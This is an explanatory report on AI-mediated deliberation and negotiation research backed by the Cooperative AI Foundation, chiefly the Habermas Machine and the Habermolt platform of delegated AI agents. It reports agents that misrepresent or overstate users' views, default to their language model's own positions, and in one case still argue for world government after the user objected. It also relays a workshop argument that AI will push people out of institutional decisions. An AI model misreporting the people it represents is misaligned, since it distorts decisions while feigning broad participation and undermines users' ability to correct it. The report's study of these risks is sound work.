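The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF)'s *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) lists Prerna Ravi of MIT, who studies how AI can support group discussion, fair participation and consensus. Michelle Si, advised by Procaccia and Doshi-Velez at Harvard, works on formal models of consensus and wants to study negotiation. Joshua Ashkinaze at the University of Michigan builds systems that simulate different perspectives and tests whether exposure to them changes people's attitudes or improves their decisions. CAIF's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2025) lists Carter Blair, who develops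 AI for deliberative forums. The biographies describe interests and plans, so they show more about where CAIF expects the subject to go than about what has been achieved.

### How far the results reach into real conflicts

Most real conflicts don't meet the benchmark's two assumptions, that every player knows exactly what the others want and that nobody can break a promise. A militia, for example, can agree to let a convoy through on Monday and stop it on Tuesday. Benac and colleagues say their game can also handle hidden preferences, but they ran their tests without them. Their results therefore concern the order and content of deals among parties who already trust each other to keep their promises.

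Some important parts of negotiation in the field can't be reduced to a list of promises. One negotiator told Ma and colleagues about drinking tea with a counterpart for weeks before the other side was ready to discuss anything of substance. Others worried about confidentiality. In a war zone, a leaked transcript could endanger the people named in it. One had nevertheless grown comfortable giving transcripts to ChatGPT after finding it useful.

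A program that finds the most profitable offer the other side will accept could help an aid agency detect poison pills, but it could also help an armed group write them. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse such methods for strategic manipulation.

Doshi-Velez's planned tests could resolve some of these doubts. The team could randomise the trials with lay users, but volunteers would have little at stake, as in simulated talks for the invented water mediator. Trials with frontline negotiators would be a more demanding test. CAIF's summary doesn't say whether they would use the tool on past cases, in simulations or in live talks. Past cases could show whether it finds options that an experienced team missed, but not whether the governor or the militia would have accepted them.

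## Deliberation tools built and tested with the Foundation's support

CAIF also helped fund Habermolt through a fellowship. Members of the public have used this website, where AI agents debate political and social questions on behalf of their users and look for a statement the whole group can accept. It follows the Habermas Machine, an earlier Google DeepMind system that CAIF did not fund.

### The Habermas Machine

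The Habermas Machine is the best-known test of AI-mediated deliberation, in which people state and revise their own views while an AI system looks for common ground among them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that political decisions get their legitimacy from reasoned public discussion.

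Suppose five people disagree about lowering the voting age. Each writes an opinion in private. A language model uses the opinions to draft several statements that the group might support. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The people then criticise the winning draft, and the system uses their criticisms to write a revised statement.

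The experiments involved 5,734 people in total. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. They also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased, and their views often moved closer together during the process.

The system's lead over human mediators was modest, and the mediators were participants assigned to the role, so professionals might have done better. Tessler and colleagues also acknowledged that the system can't check facts or keep a discussion on topic. Nobody had to act on the statements, so the results don't show whether groups, such as two towns sharing a river, would keep to a statement they had agreed on.

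Later work has focused on who gets to take part. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues discussed AI mediation in terms of a trilemma described by the political scientist James Fishkin, in which participation, equality and good discussion are hard to achieve together. A citizens' assembly, for example, lets randomly chosen people study an issue in depth, but it has room for only a few dozen. AI mediation can process far more contributions, but Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, object that it saves time for the mediator but not for the participants, who must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

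### CAIF's part in Habermolt

Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built Habermolt during the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, a three-month programme for ten people that ended in Cape Town in April 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) provided "funding and research oversight", according to its *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. AI Safety South Africa, a local organisation, ran the programme, and two other funds contributed money. CAIF therefore supported Habermolt by helping to fund a training programme, rather than by selecting it in a grant round.

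In *Fund a fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, the organisers said CAIF had pledged $100,000 on condition that they raise another $35,000, though they expected CAIF to drop the condition. They estimated that each fellow cost about $20,500. At that rate, Low and Duys together cost about $41,000, less than a fifth of CAIF's grant for humanitarian negotiation.

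CAIF's research director, Lewis Hammond, mentored fellows and is one of the paper's five authors. So is Claude Formanek, who held a CAIF PhD fellowship and worked as a research manager on the programme. Michiel Bakker of MIT, also an author, had worked on the Habermas Machine. The paper is thus an evaluation of the platform by people who built or supervised it, although they are frank about its faults.

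### From an interview to a winning statement

Low and colleagues call their approach AI-delegated deliberation. Each person has an AI agent that learns their views and deliberates for them, and the person can correct it. The agent starts by chatting with its user and saves what it learns in a text document, which it uses as its memory in every deliberation.

The agent looks through the open deliberations at intervals the user chooses, and joins those where it judges that it has enough information about the user. It then writes an opinion of two to four sentences. The user may not know that the deliberation exists. Users can also send their agent to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews them about the topic.

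Agents can read everyone's opinions and propose a consensus statement if they think an important position is missing. Each agent ranks all the proposed statements, and the platform picks the winner by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares statements two at a time. Suppose nine residents of the river valley have agents, and the three statements call for rationing water, building a dam and charging for water by the litre. The agents rank them as follows:

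- Four put rationing first, then the dam, then charges.
- Three put the dam first, then charges, then rationing.
- Two put charges first, then rationing, then the dam.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Rationing against the dam | Rationing wins 6–3 |
| The dam against charges | The dam wins 7–2 |
| Charges against rationing | Charges win 5–4 |

Every statement loses to one of the others, so the comparisons alone don't produce a winner. The Schulze method resolves this by also counting chains of victories, each as strong as the smallest winning vote in it. Rationing beats the dam directly with 6 votes. The dam's only chain to rationing goes through charges, with 7 votes and then 5, so it has a strength of 5. Rationing therefore ranks ahead of the dam, 6 to 5. It also ranks ahead of charges, because its chain through the dam has a strength of 6 and charges beat it directly with only 5 votes,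 so rationing wins.

Suppose one of the first four residents finds that their agent misunderstood them and changes its ranking to the dam, charges, rationing. Rationing now beats the dam by only 5–4, while charges beat rationing 6–3. The dam's chain to rationing rises to 6, compared with 5 in the other direction, so the dam wins. Habermolt recalculates the result after every such change. Deliberations have no fixed rounds and stay open unless their creator closes them.

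If an agent proposes a fourth statement, the platform inserts it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents reconsider. Low and colleagues call this an unbiased starting position, but it can greatly affect the result when there are few statements. In the original example, a new statement placed third in all nine rankings would lose to every other statement. If it were placed second, it would beat rationing 5–4, the dam 6–3 and charges 7–2, and so win before the agents had compared it with anything.

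### Whose opinion the agent gives

By the time of the paper, Habermolt had hosted 140 deliberations, and its 159 agents had submitted 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues wanted to know whether agents that act on their own bring their users' distinct views into the discussion. To find out, they measured how similar in meaning the opinions within each deliberation were, using a score with a maximum of 1.

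The 766 opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for the 33 that followed an interview on the topic. In the most extreme case, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory in one deliberation opened with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents with longer memories were no more distinctive. Those from agents that users ran on other software, presumably with a wider range of language models, had a similarity of 0.747, so one model's habits probably don't explain the similarity. The researchers suspect that language models in general default to their own views of a topic.

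This is indirect evidence, since opinions can also be similar because people agree, and users who sit through an interview may differ from those who don't. Jarrett and colleagues had proposed a more direct standard in 2025, under which an agent represents someone faithfully if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with that person present. Low and colleagues did not test Habermolt this way or compare the agents' opinions with those users had written themselves.

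In interviews, the agent's choice of questions can sway people's answers. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (2026), Low and Duys give the example of a ban on social media for children under 15. A parent asked about children's mental health online will lean towards the ban, but the same parent will lean against it if asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. Low and Duys suggest learning from research on AI tutors, which have to guide students to their own understanding without supplying the answer.

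Another safeguard came up at the Seoul workshop in July 2026. Team Mirai, the Japanese party that collects complaints through a chatbot, receives the AI's summary only if the citizen confirms that it matches their experience. This check would catch an agent that misreports its user, but it would be less effective against leading questions, because the parent would sincerely confirm whichever answer the question had prompted.

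### Bland winners and extra agents

Low and Duys compare their voting process to a popularity contest, in which bland statements do well because nobody objects to them. To examine this, Low and colleagues compared Habermolt's winning statements in ten deliberations with those from nine other methods. Two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, judged the statements.

To measure representativeness, the judges estimated how often an agent would prefer a method's statement to a baseline statement that a language model wrote in one step from all the opinions. To measure actionability, they scored each statement from 1 (a bare principle) to 5 (a drafted policy). The table gives the OpenAI judge's figure first.

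| Method | Representativeness | Actionability |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50%, 50% | 1.8, 1.4 |
| Habermolt | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| One step, with instructions to be specific | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |

Habermolt's statements were the most representative, but they were vague. A score of 2 means that a statement gives a direction without specifics, such as "AI systems should be transparent and accountable". The agents chose these statements even though they had instructions to rank vague ones low.

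Low and colleagues conclude that designers have to trade representativeness against specificity. The size of the trade-off depends on which model judges the statements. Going from Habermolt's method to the specific one cuts representativeness from 62% to 26% with the OpenAI model as judge, but only from 93% to 87% with Anthropic's. If the Anthropic model's figures are right, a designer could get much more usable statements with little loss of representativeness. Users could resolve this by saying which statements they recognise as their own, but the study relied on the models' judgements.

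As one remedy, the researchers propose having a language model rewrite the winning statement in more specific terms. The agents would probably need to vote again afterwards, because people often disagree about the details. Residents who all support "fair limits on water use" may disagree once the statement specifies a limit for each town.

Low and Duys also accept that people can manipulate the vote by sending in several agents or by making their agent more extreme than they are. In the original river example, a resident can overturn the result by adding two agents that rank the dam first, charges second and rationing third. Charges now beat rationing 7–4 and rationing beats the dam only 6–5, so the dam wins by 7 to 6. They call for game-theoretic research on safeguards and on how easily people can exploit different voting rules. Identity checks would stop the extra agents but not exaggeration,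 which is also a problem for the confidential go-between that CAIF has proposed for negotiators.

### Users who don't come back

Users are absent when their agents speak, so the case for delegating to agents depends heavily on users correcting what the agents say. But only 8 of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on Habermolt had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied with their opinions as submitted, but Low and Duys think the main reason for the few revisions is that nothing depended on the outcome, so users had little cause to check.

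The platform tries to draw users back with a weekly email about one action their agent has taken. A language model picks the action most likely to misrepresent the user. Low and colleagues looked at 12 cases in which users told their agent what it had got wrong. Roughly half of these cases came after a special reminder. Nine ended with a saved revision, and in the other three the user gave up.

Many of the corrections softened claims that were too strong. One user changed a description of AI from "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure". The platform instructs agents not to hedge or present both sides, which may have contributed to the overly strong claims. Another user found an opinion too technical to understand. A third objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point in its rewrite but still argued for world government, and the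 user left without saving the new version.

A successful correction usually updates the agent's memory and so affects what the agent writes in future, but similar opinions in earlier deliberations stay as they were unless the user finds and changes each one. Users have more to correct as the agent does more for them. The platform also can't distinguish between someone fixing an error and someone changing their mind. Low and colleagues propose asking users which it is, and dividing the memory into separate entries so that the platform can trace each one to the opinions it influenced.

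In the Cooperative AI Foundation's post, Low and Duys write that they first treated revision as an afterthought and now consider it the most important part. Without it, they say, an agent ends up reflecting the company that built its language model. They want agents to recognise when they are only guessing at a user's view, and they want deliberations to matter enough that people return. Higher stakes would give people more reason to manipulate the vote, so the problems of retention and manipulation need to be solved together.

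### Losing the habit of argument

Deliberation is also supposed to change the people who take part, as they hear objections, sharpen their views and get used to dealing with opponents. In Habermolt the agents do most of the deliberating, and users may see only the winning statement. Low and Duys acknowledge that people's civic skills could decay as a result. They also accept that predicting what someone would say doesn't give an agent a mandate to act for that person.

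They reply that agents should be used where people are absent because including them costs too much, such as on a tenants' committee that most tenants never attend. The agents would not replace anyone who already takes part. This is a reasonable defence, but it depends on organisers keeping to that use. A council that can consult 10,000 agents cheaply may decide that it no longer needs to pay for a citizens' assembly.

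*New Paper*, an announcement from DemocracyNext, which works on citizens' assemblies, distinguishes uses of AI that complement people's deliberation from uses that compete with it. A project presented in Seoul is an example of the first kind. Euiyoung Kim of Seoul National University ran an assembly of 50 randomly chosen residents on climate policy, with an online platform for everyone else. AI helped people outside the assembly word their submissions clearly and showed the assembly which views many people shared, while the assembly members still did the deliberating.

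### What CAIF's meetings made of such tools

In October 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation raised the general question in a post about its retreat, titled *AI-Facilitated Human Cooperation: What Would Success Look Like?* At the Seoul workshop nine months later, participants generally agreed that AI works best in narrow roles that support human decisions. Many thought it would do more for citizens' assemblies by helping members reflect and listen than by simulating a larger crowd.

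Habermolt was among the projects on show. The Foundation reports that Audrey Tang, one of its trustees, became one of the platform's most active users, and that the petition site Change.org has since hired Low and Duys.

The workshop's closing poll ran on Pol.is, a website that maps where people agree based on their votes on short statements. Participants cast 1,165 votes, or about 20 each. They disagreed most with a prediction that by 2036 people will be better off handing decisions to AI agents because people don't know what they want.

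They also had reason to expect most current tools to fail under real political incentives. A mayor who needs the farmers' votes has a reason to ignore a consensus statement that limits irrigation, however many residents support it. If the statement were binding, the farmers would have a reason to flood the platform with agents. Trials with nothing at stake include neither pressure. Team Mirai has succeeded in real politics, winning eleven seats in Japan's lower house in February 2026, but much of what it proposes is modest and meets little opposition, such as offering men the HPV vaccine.

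David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave the workshop a more general reason for pessimism. He argues that as AI gets better at running companies, markets and governments, competition will push these institutions to remove people from their decisions. A government that answers to its citizens will fall behind one that puts growth first. On this view, better ways to find out what citizens want don't help much, because the institutions have less and less reason to act on what they learn.

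Someone from CAIF objected that "every Malthusian prediction in history has been wrong", citing the synthetic fertiliser that let food production keep up with population. Duvenaud's personal judgement was that the odds of things going well are about one in five, and he said the solution must go beyond making a single model work as intended. His argument assumes that voters, courts and laws won't restrain institutions.

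Delegating deliberation to AI agents could even make it harder to notice that people have been removed from the process. Low and colleagues warn that agents which misrepresent their users could distort decisions "while creating the appearance of broad participation". An institution could then claim to have consulted thousands of citizens who were unaware of the question.

The poll recorded only opinions, but a town could test the participants' prediction on a small scale by using a deliberation platform to decide part of its budget. It could then check who tried to manipulate the vote and whether officials spent the money as agreed.
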